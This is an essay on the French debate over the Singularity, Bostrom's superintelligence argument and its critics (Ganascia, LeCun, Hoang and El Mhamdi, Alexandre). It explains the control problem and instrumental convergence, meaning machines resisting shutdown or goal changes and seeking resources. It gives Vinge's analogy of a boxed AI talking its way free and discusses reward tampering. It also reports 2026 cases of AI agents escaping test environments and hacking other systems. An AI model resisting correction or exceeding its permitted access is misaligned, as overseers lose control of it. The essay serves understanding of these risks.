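# The French debate on the Singularity and superintelligence, 2014 to 2019

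## The Singularity, Bostrom's argument and their arrival in France

The Singularity is a supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and technical change escapes human prediction or control. English-speaking mathematicians and engineers developed the idea from the 1960s onwards, and French philosophers came to it late. Between 2014 and 2019 it became the subject of a public argument in France, where scientists, essayists and entrepreneurs disagreed over whether machines would overtake humans and whether that prospect should worry anyone. Much of the argument goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which French writers tended to group with older forecasts that rest on very different reasoning.

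### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

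Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the Singularity its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways of getting there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Based on the steady progress of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He had no faith in Good's docile machine. He compared such a machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and who, over some years of the prisoner's own time, would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set the prisoner free.

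Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whom Google hired in 2012, popularised the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), published in French as *Humanité 2.0*. Alexandre Lacroix (2014) summarised the book for readers of *Philosophie magazine* in *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l'éternité) !*. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into epochs (physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology) and expects the next one to begin around 2045, with the fusion of technology and human intelligence. He predicts that people will then be half biological and half electronic, and will be able to live for ever by loading their consciousness onto a computer and keeping backups.

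These writings contain three claims that later authors often conflated. The first, that computing power grows exponentially, is about hardware, and anyone can check it against a catalogue. Good's claim that self-improving machines would far surpass us is about design, and depends on whether each improvement in a machine's ability to build machines makes the next one easier or harder. Kurzweil's claim that humans will merge with machines is a prediction about what people will do to their own bodies and minds.

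A reader can accept any one of them and reject the rest. Vinge described a future in which hardware becomes very powerful but nobody manages to automate its design, so performance levels off and no superhuman intelligence emerges. A runaway need not lead to a merger, since the machines might leave us behind. And people could have implants for a century without any computer designing its successor.

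### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom is concerned with runaway growth in machine intelligence and what follows it. He uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and asks how one might come about, how fast, and what it would do. His book is dense, and *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) describes it as a curious title to see on a best-seller list. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Miles Brundage, 2015) briefly summarizes the steps of the book's argument and the objections that other researchers had raised by then.

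Bostrom begins with five possible routes to superintelligence. Programmers might build an artificial intelligence (AI) directly, or copy a human brain into software and run it faster. Genetic selection might raise human ability, interfaces might join brains to computers, and large networks of people and machines might become very intelligent as a whole. Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route because software, unlike a brain, can be copied, edited and given more memory. He also borrows the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison, in which the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine that keeps improving would not stay at the human level for long.

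How long depends on what Bostrom calls the takeoff. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Dividing the first by the second gives the rate of improvement. In an invented example, a team supplies 10 units of effort a year and each extra point of intelligence takes 10 units, so the system gains one point a year. If the system also supplies one unit of effort a year for every point it has, then at 10 points it matches the team's effort, and the gain rises to (10 + 10) ÷ 10 = 2 points a year. Beyond this "crossover", the system contributes more to its own improvement than the team does. At 90 points, the gain is (10 + 90) ÷ 10 = 10 points a year, and the team supplies a tenth of the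 effort.

The explosion in this example depends on each point taking the same number of units to gain. If a point takes 20 units at level 10 and 100 units at level 90, the system gains only one point a year for ever. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, similarly suggested that research might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, doubted the fraction itself, since she found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster. The economist Robin Hanson disputed a further step, Bostrom's scenario in which one project gains such a lead that it can impose its goals on the whole world. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, and that no single project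 could improve them all much faster than everyone else does. Bostrom allows that the takeoff might be slow, and argues only that a fast or moderate one is likely enough to deserve preparation.

Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could be dangerous because great intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, because by intelligence he means only how well an agent achieves its goals. In principle, a mind as powerful as Einstein's could have the sole goal of counting the blades of grass in a yard.

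Bostrom adds the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones. They have reason to preserve themselves, keep their goals from changing, improve their own thinking and technology, and acquire resources. An agent that counts blades of grass bears no malice, but it will count less grass if someone switches it off or changes its goal. With more resources, it can count more and check its results.

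Together the two theses create the control problem, which is how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they intend. A superintelligence would by default do what its makers asked for, which may be quite different from what they wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a machine told to keep people safe and happy, which might seal them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom examines the obvious remedies, such as an "oracle" that can only answer questions, and finds most of them surprisingly dangerous. He offers better ones, but Brundage judged that none was detailed enough to build soon.

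Bostrom's argument does not depend on a date, so refuting Kurzweil's timeline does not refute it. Bostrom reports that experts saw a fairly sizeable chance of human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century, and a real chance of its coming much sooner or much later. But the steps of his argument are the same for 2040 as for 2140, and a later date only leaves more time for the work.

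Bostrom's argument requires a machine that selects effective means to an end, but the machine need not be conscious. Lacroix's report shows how easily people confuse this ability with consciousness. He interviewed the American philosopher John Searle, who told him that no computer has ever played chess, because the machine swaps zeros and ones and a human observer interprets the result as a game. Even if Searle is right, the computer's opponent has still lost, and a machine that acquired resources in the same mindless way would still have them. Searle's point would count against Bostrom only if it implied a limit on what machines can do.

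### The French reception, 2013 to 2017

The French philosopher François Kammerer, of the University of Paris IV, took the Singularity seriously a year before Bostrom's book appeared. In *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* (2013), he observed that philosophical discussion in French had mostly been "of a higher order". Philosophers treated talk of the Singularity as a kind of prophecy and interpreted it from a distance, without asking whether it was true. Kammerer followed the Australian philosopher David Chalmers, who had put Good's reasoning into deductive form. The first premise is that there will one day be an AI with human-level intelligence. If there is, there will be an AI+, more intelligent than the cleverest human, and if there is an AI+, there will be an AI++, at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice.

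Kammerer found each premise plausible and saw no adequate counterexample to any of them. Bengio's wall of complexity looks like one, since it would let machines reach our level, or slightly exceed it, but go no further. Kammerer did, however, draw a distinction that later writers neglected, between an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed, in which processors double their pace at ever shorter intervals. He noted that the explosion of speed may be less essential to the thesis.

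He concluded instead that an atheist and materialist should take seriously the possibility of a "theogony", the future birth of a godlike being that could offer humans something close to salvation. This required him to assume that human minds will move into machines and survive the transfer, an assumption closer to Kurzweil's views than to Bostrom's. He expressly left aside whether a Singularity would be desirable. In a footnote, he quoted Good on the last invention humans need ever make, but omitted Good's condition that the machine be docile.

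Lacroix's October 2014 article, reported from California, brought the subject to a wider public. Most of it concerns immortality, implants and the market for health, but Lacroix also visited Yudkowsky, whose worry falls under the control problem. A machine that optimises a society might calculate that it would be more efficient without its old and disabled members, so its designers must make it benevolent. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should always act on what people at the time think is good. Lacroix asked what would happen under a totalitarian regime whose population agreed on genocide, and got no real answer. His question shows how hard it is to find an instruction that people would not regret.

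Three months later, on 11 January 2015, the American non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories asked for more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction. But Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had all signed it, and Live Science ran the headline *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*.

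The list of signatories does not support that headline. Bengio signed, although he doubted the whole notion of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, the Frenchman who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, and a press pack from the Collège de France (2016) presented him as cautious about the fantasies that the new techniques inspired. One could sign without believing in any Singularity. A second letter from the same institute, in July 2015, added to the confusion. Hawking and Musk signed that one too, but it concerned a separate issue. As Gènéthique reported in *Openletter from experts protesting against autonomous weapon systems* (2015), it called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

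Olivier Ezratty, a consultant and lecturer on the digital industries, approached the Singularity as a question of industrial policy in *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité*, published on his blog, Opinions Libres, in May 2015. He presented a single thesis, that machines would exceed human intelligence around 2030 to 2040, and cited both Bostrom and Kurzweil as its proponents. He mentioned the loss of control only in a clause. Ezratty called the idea a mixture of forecasting and fiction, "perhaps a fantasy", but thought it politically central because the intermediate steps would arrive gradually and people would feel them within ten years. He expected white-collar workers to lose jobs and American companies to own the technology, while French ministers worried about the fate of the video site Dailymotion. His remedies, long-term European research projects and better financing, would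 make just as much sense if no machine ever reached human level.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the game of Go. In *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle* (2016), written that spring, Ezratty judged the advance modest and highly specialised. He then examined the exponential curves behind forecasts like Kurzweil's. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. If every part of a laptop had improved at that pace, a 2016 model would outperform its 2006 predecessor by a factor of at least 32. Ezratty compared two high-end machines of the same make and found a processor 3.7 times as fast, graphics 12 times as fast and Wi-Fi 24 times as fast. The iPhone's processor had become 18 times faster in eight years, slightly more than the factor of 16 that doubling every two years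 would give. He also noticed that Kurzweil's chart of computing power had not been updated since 2006.

This is a useful but limited test of the claim about hardware. A laptop is weak evidence about AI, and Ezratty himself pointed out that heavy computation was moving to remote servers and specialised chips. His results bear only on the date of a Singularity, and he conceded in the same article that one was possible: the brain is a hugely complex machine, but only a machine, so people can in principle imitate it. He says little about runaway improvement, and a slower Moore's law would not refute it, since Good's machine improves designs as well as chips.

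Dunod published a French translation of Bostrom's text in 2017, the same year as *Le Mythe de la Singularité*, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's book against the idea. Some of Bostrom's argument had already reached France in simpler form through his TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), which circulated with a French title and summary. The summary repeats the phrase about humanity's last invention, again without Good's condition.

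Dunod's presentation of *Superintelligence* includes none of Kurzweil's claims about a date, immortality or a merger with machines. Dunod presents the problem as how to make sure that a superintelligence will not prove hostile to human survival. "Hostile" is slightly inaccurate, since the grass counter means no harm. The presentation also opens with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and his three laws of robotics, which is more misleading because it suggests that building in the right rules would solve the problem. Vinge had explained in 1993 that he expected this approach to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

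Dunod quotes two lines from the press. *Cerveau & Psycho*, a popular magazine on psychology and the brain, called the book "passionnant", which does not convey Bostrom's argument. The more informative line, from *Le Monde*, describes a philosopher who asks what technical means might avert the worst in artificial intelligence. This is the control problem, which does not depend on Kurzweil's forecast. Three years earlier, *Philosophie magazine* had covered the year 2045 and the backups at length, but the problem of control only in a single interview.

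## Ganascia's case that the Singularity is a myth

The main French case against the Singularity came from an AI researcher, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a professor of computer science in Paris who trained in both engineering and philosophy. In September 2016 he became chair of the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and in 2017 he published *Le mythe de la singularité*, a 135-page essay whose subtitle asks whether people should fear artificial intelligence. In its summary, the publisher calls both Kurzweil and Bostrom "technogourous" and describes their message as a new millenarianism. Although the summary groups the two together, most of Ganascia's objections are strong against Kurzweil and much weaker against Bostrom.

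### Curves, knowledge and will

Ganascia's case begins with the exponential curve. Philippe Leroux and Serge Larivée, of the Université de Montréal, based *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025) on his book and added their own objections, including that Moore's law is only an observed trend, which must end when engineers can shrink the components of a chip no further. Companies also interpret the law to suit themselves. In 2022 the head of Nvidia announced the end of Moore's law while launching new graphics processors. A few days later the head of the chip maker Intel, who had investors to convince, said it still held.

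Leroux and Larivée also find it contradictory that believers in the Singularity trust the curve to continue smoothly yet expect it to end in a sudden break with all earlier history. This is less contradictory than it seems, because a steady cause can have an abrupt effect, as when water over a constant flame comes to the boil. The neurobiologist Yehezkel Ben-Ari made a better objection in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution* (2017), on Le Blog de Benari, where he welcomed Ganascia's book as a cold shower for pseudo-scientists. Kurzweil extends his curve back to the origin of life, and Ben-Ari pointed out that the mass extinctions, the oldest of them 445 million years ago, do not fit an exponential function. This weakens Kurzweil's law of history, but the arguments of Good and Bostrom do not depend on such a law.

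The next argument is that more computing does not mean more intelligence. Leroux and Larivée argue that a faster machine processes data more efficiently without gaining any new property. Ganascia starts from definitions. In an article for *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), an issue of Le Courrier de l'UNESCO, he describes AI as a scientific discipline that simulates the separate faculties of intelligence on computers. It rests on the conjecture that one can describe every cognitive function, perhaps even scientific discovery, precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. He writes that sixty years of research have neither refuted this conjecture nor proved it beyond dispute. He uses "IA forte" (strong AI) to mean an artificial entity that would rival human beings, an idea he attributes to science fiction.

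Ganascia says that no experiment or observation supports the forecast that machines will rival humanity, though he does not call human-level machines impossible. He recalls that earlier forecasts went badly. In 1958 the American researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, but in 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer. The example only partly supports Ganascia's case, because a machine did defeat the world champion in 1997, almost thirty years after Simon's deadline.

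Ganascia's view of what machines can discover is less clear. Leroux and Larivée cite his book for the claim that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes what is already known. In their example, a program that finds a cancer on an X-ray succeeds because of the medical knowledge that people transferred to it. Ganascia is less categorical in his UNESCO article. He describes machines that build knowledge from masses of data, help to prove theorems and reprogram themselves from their own experience, and he grants that they exceed our cognitive faculties in most domains. In an interview about the book, La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he set the limit at imagination, saying that machines would not start writing great novels but could simulate parts of the creative process. His own group had built a program that improvised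 jazz well enough to interest musicians.

Ganascia's conclusion that machines pose no existential risk rests on his claim that they have no will of their own. In the UNESCO article, he argues that a machine has technical autonomy, in that a chain of material causes runs from the information it takes in to the decision it produces, but no moral autonomy. It may baffle or mislead us in the course of an action, but it remains bound to the objectives we have given it.

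Bostrom could accept all of this. The machine that counts blades of grass resists being switched off because it never departs from its objective. To conclude that a machine is safe because it pursues the goals we set, one must also show that people can set goals they would still endorse when something far more capable pursues them. Ganascia's team works on a small version of this problem. In its "computational ethics", a program examines the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those that best fit the prescriptions it has received. Whether those prescriptions express what people want is again the control problem. Bostrom's argument also does not depend on Moore's law.

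### Prophets and arsonist firefighters

Ganascia also explains why so many people believe the story. Ben-Ari singled out his parallel with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world to come. Stanislas Deprez's review *Humain, transhumain* (January 2018) credits a related comparison to the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier. In 2009, Besnier described transhumanism as a revival of the dualism of the ancient gnostics, who thought that spirit was trapped in matter and could escape it. Deprez mentions Ganascia's book in a single sentence, as an example of the ironic or indignant rebuttals that the fashion for transhumanism had provoked.

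The religious comparison fits the hope of uploading the mind, because uploading requires a mind that can leave its body. Ganascia wrote a novel about this hope under the name Gabriel Naëj, in which a mother arranges for her consciousness to be downloaded after her death and, to her son's dismay, chooses the body of a sex robot. The comparison fits Bostrom poorly, since he doesn't promise anyone salvation. Deprez asked how Bostrom's warning of destruction by a superintelligence differs from a religious prophecy. One difference is that the warning rests on premises, which critics such as Hanson and Grace could attack one by one.

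Ganascia's most political charge is that the people who raise the alarm are "pompiers pyromanes", firefighters who start fires. Technology entrepreneurs warn against AI while investing huge sums in it. According to Leroux and Larivée, he suggests several motives, including a taste for excess, free publicity and political gain. He expanded on the political motive in an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. He said the digital giants tend to take over the functions that define a state, such as internal security, justice and defence. Because they are also rivals, he expected a new feudalism. He said the essayist Laurent Alexandre had excellent intuitions on this point, but found Alexandre's claims about selecting embryos for intelligence excessive.

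The concern about power is serious whether or not a superintelligence ever exists, but it is a weak argument against the Singularity. A claim may be true even if a company has a motive for repeating it, and Good and Vinge made their claims decades before anyone had such products to sell. Denying the danger can also serve a company's interests, and the best-known French figure to deny it was the head of Facebook's AI laboratory.

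### LeCun's different scepticism

Yann LeCun is one of the inventors of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI. His doubts in 2016 arose because the machines of the time learned from thousands of examples that people had labelled, whereas humans discover the world without a teacher. Until researchers solved that problem, he said in the Collège de France press pack, "we will be unable to build intelligent systems".

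He was more explicit about the future in an interview, *Apprendre aux machines à penser* (2017). He said that machines already surpassed human performance fairly easily in some specific domains. To decide as humans do, they would need the ability to predict, the ability to plan a sequence of actions towards a result, and intentions. He left the question of whether they would ever have all three to philosophy and futurology. But even if people built intelligent machines with their own intentions, he saw no rational or scientific argument that they would act out a scenario like *The Matrix*, in which machines enslave humanity. He worried most about inequality, and he thought a universal basic income was worth considering.

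LeCun's position is often summarised as the view that machines will surpass us but will not want to dominate us. In the 2017 interview he was clear that they would not want to dominate us, but he only partly endorsed the claim that they will surpass us, since he spoke of specific domains and of fully autonomous machines that would learn by prediction. His 2019 book *Quand la machine apprend* (*When Machines Learn*) is about machines that acquire through experience abilities once considered uniquely human. In 2024 an interviewer told Ganascia, as if it were common knowledge, that LeCun believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform all human cognitive tasks.

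Ganascia and LeCun both consider machines harmless, but for incompatible reasons. Ganascia argues that machines have no will, while LeCun supposes that they have one and finds them harmless anyway. LeCun's argument is bolder, but it answers a fear of ambitious machines that Bostrom does not share. LeCun also said that AI is an opportunity for humanity provided that it stays under our control. He expected people to train virtual assistants to behave well, much as they bring up children, which first requires people to agree on the values to teach. Bostrom's question is how people can keep AI under control when it is more capable than they are.

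### Hoang and El Mhamdi's reply

In November 2019 Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, two French-speaking researchers at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, presented a book that starts from the condition LeCun took for granted. Hoang is a mathematician with a popular YouTube channel, and El Mhamdi specialises in distributed machine learning. The book's title, *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour"), refers to the work of making AI robustly beneficial. They had summarised the book chapter by chapter on an online forum before publication. They argue that making AI beneficial is urgent and extremely difficult, and that people with every kind of talent should therefore have the best conditions to work on it.

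The case for urgency does not require a superintelligence. "We don't need to invoke far-fetched, sophisticated AI", El Mhamdi said in EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* (2019). He and his colleagues use YouTube's video recommendation program as their main example. Two billion users were watching more than a billion hours a day, and recommendations led to about 70% of the views. They argue that such systems already kill by spreading anti-vaccination propaganda and hatred of minorities in Myanmar, as a side effect of maximising attention.

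They explain the mechanism with reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward over time:

expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an invented example, the reward is minutes watched and γ is 0.9. A calm video holds a viewer for 10 minutes before they leave, so it is worth 10. An infuriating video holds the viewer for only 6 minutes but leads to two more 6-minute videos, so it is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26. The program picks the infuriating video, doing exactly what its makers asked without having a will in Ganascia's sense.

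Ganascia could fairly blame YouTube's owners, who chose to reward attention, but Hoang and El Mhamdi argue that well-meaning owners would face the same difficulty. People disagree about what an AI should aim at, so someone must design a way of voting on it. People's stated preferences are also inconsistent and often differ from what they would want on reflection. A capable program might tamper with the mechanism that delivers its reward, as drug users do with theirs. An off switch is not a simple remedy either, because stopping YouTube's program would mean persuading much of the company's board, and a tired engineer, a blackmailer or a hacker could end up controlling the switch. For each difficulty, Hoang and El Mhamdi point to research that could begin at once, from voting theory to systems that keep working when some of their computers fail or send false information.

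They also answer the objection that human-level AI is merely possible. In 2019 they put the probability of its arriving by 2025 at at least 1%, which they considered very conservative, and argued that this was enough to justify extreme concern. The figure is a judgement based on expert surveys and the record of past forecasts, and it should not be relied on heavily. The reasoning is still sound, because people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. To avoid a dispute with sceptics, they added that their case for urgency would hold without this argument. They did not drop the longer-term worry, and in *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), the Swiss programme Avis d'experts presented superintelligence as a major issue for both of them.

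One reader of the summary raised an objection close to Ganascia's, that an AI is only a function that makes predictions from input variables. The authors agreed that treating AI as a person has bad side effects, but found that doing so carefully was very useful for anticipating what a system that learns from rewards will do. Other readers persuaded them to drop their original title, "AI kills".

### Ganascia after ChatGPT

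In a *Le Monde* interview that the CNRS Ethics Committee announced in October 2020, Ganascia called for serious reflection on the limits to impose on AI development. But he still rejected Bostrom's view after chatbots arrived, replying "Absolutely not!" when asked in Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024) whether he was ready to change his mind.

Ganascia separated ideas that the publicity for his book had conflated. He said that AGI has nothing to do with mind uploading, which features in some versions of the Singularity, but that it would be a gateway to Bostrom's superintelligence. He found it exciting that a few probabilities could reproduce so much of language, and he enjoyed defeating chatbots with logic puzzles. He also said that Vinge's date for the Singularity, 2023, had passed, but this was premature because Vinge's range ran to 2030.

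Ganascia's central argument in 2024 was that intelligence cannot be general, because it is a bundle of abilities that vary from person to person. He allowed that machines might emulate each of these abilities better than we do, but argued that they would still not be more intelligent than us, since they have no consciousness. Ganascia thereby concedes what Bostrom needs for his argument, since Bostrom's superintelligence does not have to be conscious.

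Ganascia cited Blaise Pascal on the will. Pascal wrote in the seventeenth century that his calculating machine came closer to thought than anything animals do, but showed no sign of a will. Ganascia said that a car with feelings might refuse to drive its owner to the beach because of the sand, and that such a machine would be a disaster but fortunately does not exist. He said the people to watch are those who own the technology, and named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as the danger. He also said that Elon Musk's plan to put chips in people's heads would lead to the worst dictatorship ever imagined.

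Others still argue along these lines in Paris. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Arthur Cerf (2026) interviewed the American machine-learning pioneer for *Libération*. Jordan, who now works at Inria, France's national institute for digital research, called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that it does real harm when it dominates public discussion. He blamed a circle of young people around San Francisco who have never built products for real users, a criticism that does not settle what the machines can do.

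### The evidence of 2026

The claim that machines only process what is already known, which Leroux and Larivée took from Ganascia's book, has fared worst. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). The model drew on human mathematics, as every mathematician does, but nobody had known the answer, so the model cannot have found it in its training data. The result refutes both the claim from Ganascia's book and Leroux and Larivée's own stronger one, that AI can produce nothing beyond the data people give it. It does not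 contradict Ganascia's more careful position of 2018, which left open whether computers could make scientific discoveries.

Ganascia's claim that machines do not set their own aims also holds, at least on this evidence, because Erdős posed the problem. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2026) treat autonomy as the condition for finding new problems as well as solving open ones. A machine without autonomy could still be extremely useful or dangerous.

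The logic puzzles of 2024 are weak evidence about current systems. The American evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure does not cover everything people do. It also does not measure consciousness, so anyone who includes consciousness in the definition of intelligence can still deny that machines are intelligent, whatever they achieve.

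Ganascia's answer on self-improvement looks the most dated. When his interviewer suggested in 2024 that a machine could reprogram itself, he replied that this was the definition of machine learning and nothing new. A learning program does adjust itself based on examples, but Good meant a machine that designs its successor, and machines now do part of that work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

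This establishes a feedback loop that still includes people, but not an explosion. An explosion would require the gains to continue as the remaining problems get harder, which a single doubling of speed cannot show. Outsiders also cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Ganascia can no longer call machines improving machines an old story, though he can still say that no Singularity has occurred.

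Ganascia's argument from the will remains untested, but it is now less reassuring than he found it. In December 2026, Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents are evidence that a machine can cross the limits its makers set without having a will, since nothing about them suggests that the agents wanted anything in Ganascia's sense.

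## Alexandre and Ferry on enhanced humans and intelligent machines

Ganascia was trying to calm a public that other French authors had alarmed. One of them was Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who had co-founded the health website Doctissimo. In January 2017 he spoke about AI for twenty minutes at the Senate, and within weeks the video had 1.25 million views on Facebook, according to L'Obs in *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). The magazine ranked him among the most sought-after speakers in France, alongside the philosopher Luc Ferry, a former education minister. Both men published books on human enhancement. Alexandre presented it as a defence against machines, while Ferry treated it mainly as a medical question.

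### From cheap intelligence to brain implants

Alexandre's argument in *La guerre des intelligences* (2017) starts from the difference in training time between people and machines. According to the publisher's summary, it takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist and a few hours to educate an AI. Alexandre called the machines of 2017 "still utterly unintelligent", as Worldcrunch reported in *Artificial Intelligence will disrupt entire parts of our lives*, and did not expect any to approach the versatility of a brain before 2030. But a machine that does one task cheaply can replace an expensive specialist, so he expected AI to compete with radiologists quickly and with general practitioners only later.

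In his chapter on schools, *La première métamorphose de l'école* (2017), Alexandre sorts jobs by how much manual work and thought they involve. He expects office jobs that need little training, such as basic bookkeeping, to disappear first. He expects radiologists and software developers to be strongly affected by 2030, because they work with symbols and their long studies do not protect them. Cleaners are safe for perhaps twenty years, since a robot versatile enough to replace them costs more than a million dollars. The safest workers, such as the chef Alain Passard, combine manual skill with invention.

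Alexandre argues that French schools steer children towards areas where AI will overtake them. He says classrooms have changed only in the colour of the board since 1920, while operating theatres have changed almost completely. A teacher with thirty pupils has to teach to the middle of the ability range, and so loses both the quickest and the slowest. Teachers also choose their methods by intuition, as doctors did in the 1950s. Alexandre wants schools to run randomised trials, and he cites an early AIDS drug that specialists thought too good to need testing. The authorities insisted on a trial against a placebo, and the patients who took the drug died sooner. This proposal is the soundest part of his case, and it would be good advice whatever happened to AI.

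Alexandre's remedy is to adapt teaching to each pupil. From 2020, software would adjust exercises to a child's difficulties, much as Amazon adjusts its suggestions. Later, recordings of brain activity and the child's genome would guide the pace and method, and from about 2030 teaching would become a science. Teachers would stay, because children's motivation depends on charisma, and he would have TEDx organisers train them.

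Alexandre thinks even the best teaching can only delay people falling behind AI, because brains change little while AI keeps improving. He predicts that by 2035 people who want to keep up will be able to choose "biological eugenics or electronic neuroaugmentation", or combine them. Both are forms of neuro-enhancement, which means raising mental ability by technical means. With the first, parents would select and improve embryos for intelligence, and with the second, implants would alter what a brain knows.

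This last step follows less easily than the others. A child whose parents selected the embryo in 2035 would compete for work with the machines of the late 2050s. If AI improves as fast as Alexandre says, selection is far too slow. His ranking of jobs also fits badly with the idea that a high intelligence quotient (IQ) protects people, since he expects radiologists to suffer before cleaners do. He credits Passard with the IQ of a student at the elite École polytechnique, but many programmers have that too and lack the chef's manual skill.

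### IQ and heredity

Alexandre's case for embryo selection depends on schooling being unable to close the gaps in intelligence, so he relies heavily on heredity. Luc Picard (2018), an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, examined his claims in a review also titled *La Guerre des Intelligences*. Alexandre calls intelligence the mother of all inequalities and reports a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with low and very high IQs. He says that DNA determines at least half of our intelligence, and that school is an obsolete technology because "everything happens before birth".

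Picard thought the claims were documented but needed qualifying, and he took the qualifications from the book itself. Alexandre reports that the average French IQ fell by 4 points between 1990 and 2009, and that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by 8 points. He adds that latrines raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because they prevent infections that harm children's brains. Cannabis and latrines affect IQ after birth, and a population's genes hardly change over the 19 years in which the French average fell.

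The figure of one half is a heritability, which geneticists define as a ratio:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

Heritability is the share of variance, or spread around the average, that is linked to genetic differences within one population in its present conditions. It does not split any one person's intelligence into an inherited half and an acquired half. IQ is usually scaled to a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a variance of 225 (15²). If heritability is 0.5, and genes and surroundings act independently, then 112.5 of that variance comes from everything other than genes. Even people with identical genes would then have scores with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, the square root of 112.5. And if every school improved equally, the whole population could gain 10 points while heritability stayed at 0.5. School can therefore matter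 a great deal even if Alexandre's figure is right. The researchers he cites on British exam results at 16 drew a milder conclusion than he did, that children should shape their own education around their aptitudes.

Two French commentators, Édouard Tétreau and Laetitia Strauch-Bonart, objected that there is more to being human than cognitive ability. Alexandre replied in *Plugged in*, an article translated by Worldcrunch. He accused intellectual elites of class selfishness, and of making IQ a taboo to protect their own monopoly while the less gifted fall behind. "We don't need a universal income; we need universal brain development", he wrote. This attacks his critics' motives but doesn't answer their objection, because one can want to help people who are struggling without measuring their needs by IQ.

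Alexandre's own proposals did not always help the people he accused the elites of abandoning. One example is his February 2018 column in *L'Express*, listed in a Mines Paris bibliography, titled "Encourageons les femmes douées à avoir plus d'enfants" (let us encourage gifted women to have more children).

### Europe's lag and hostile machines

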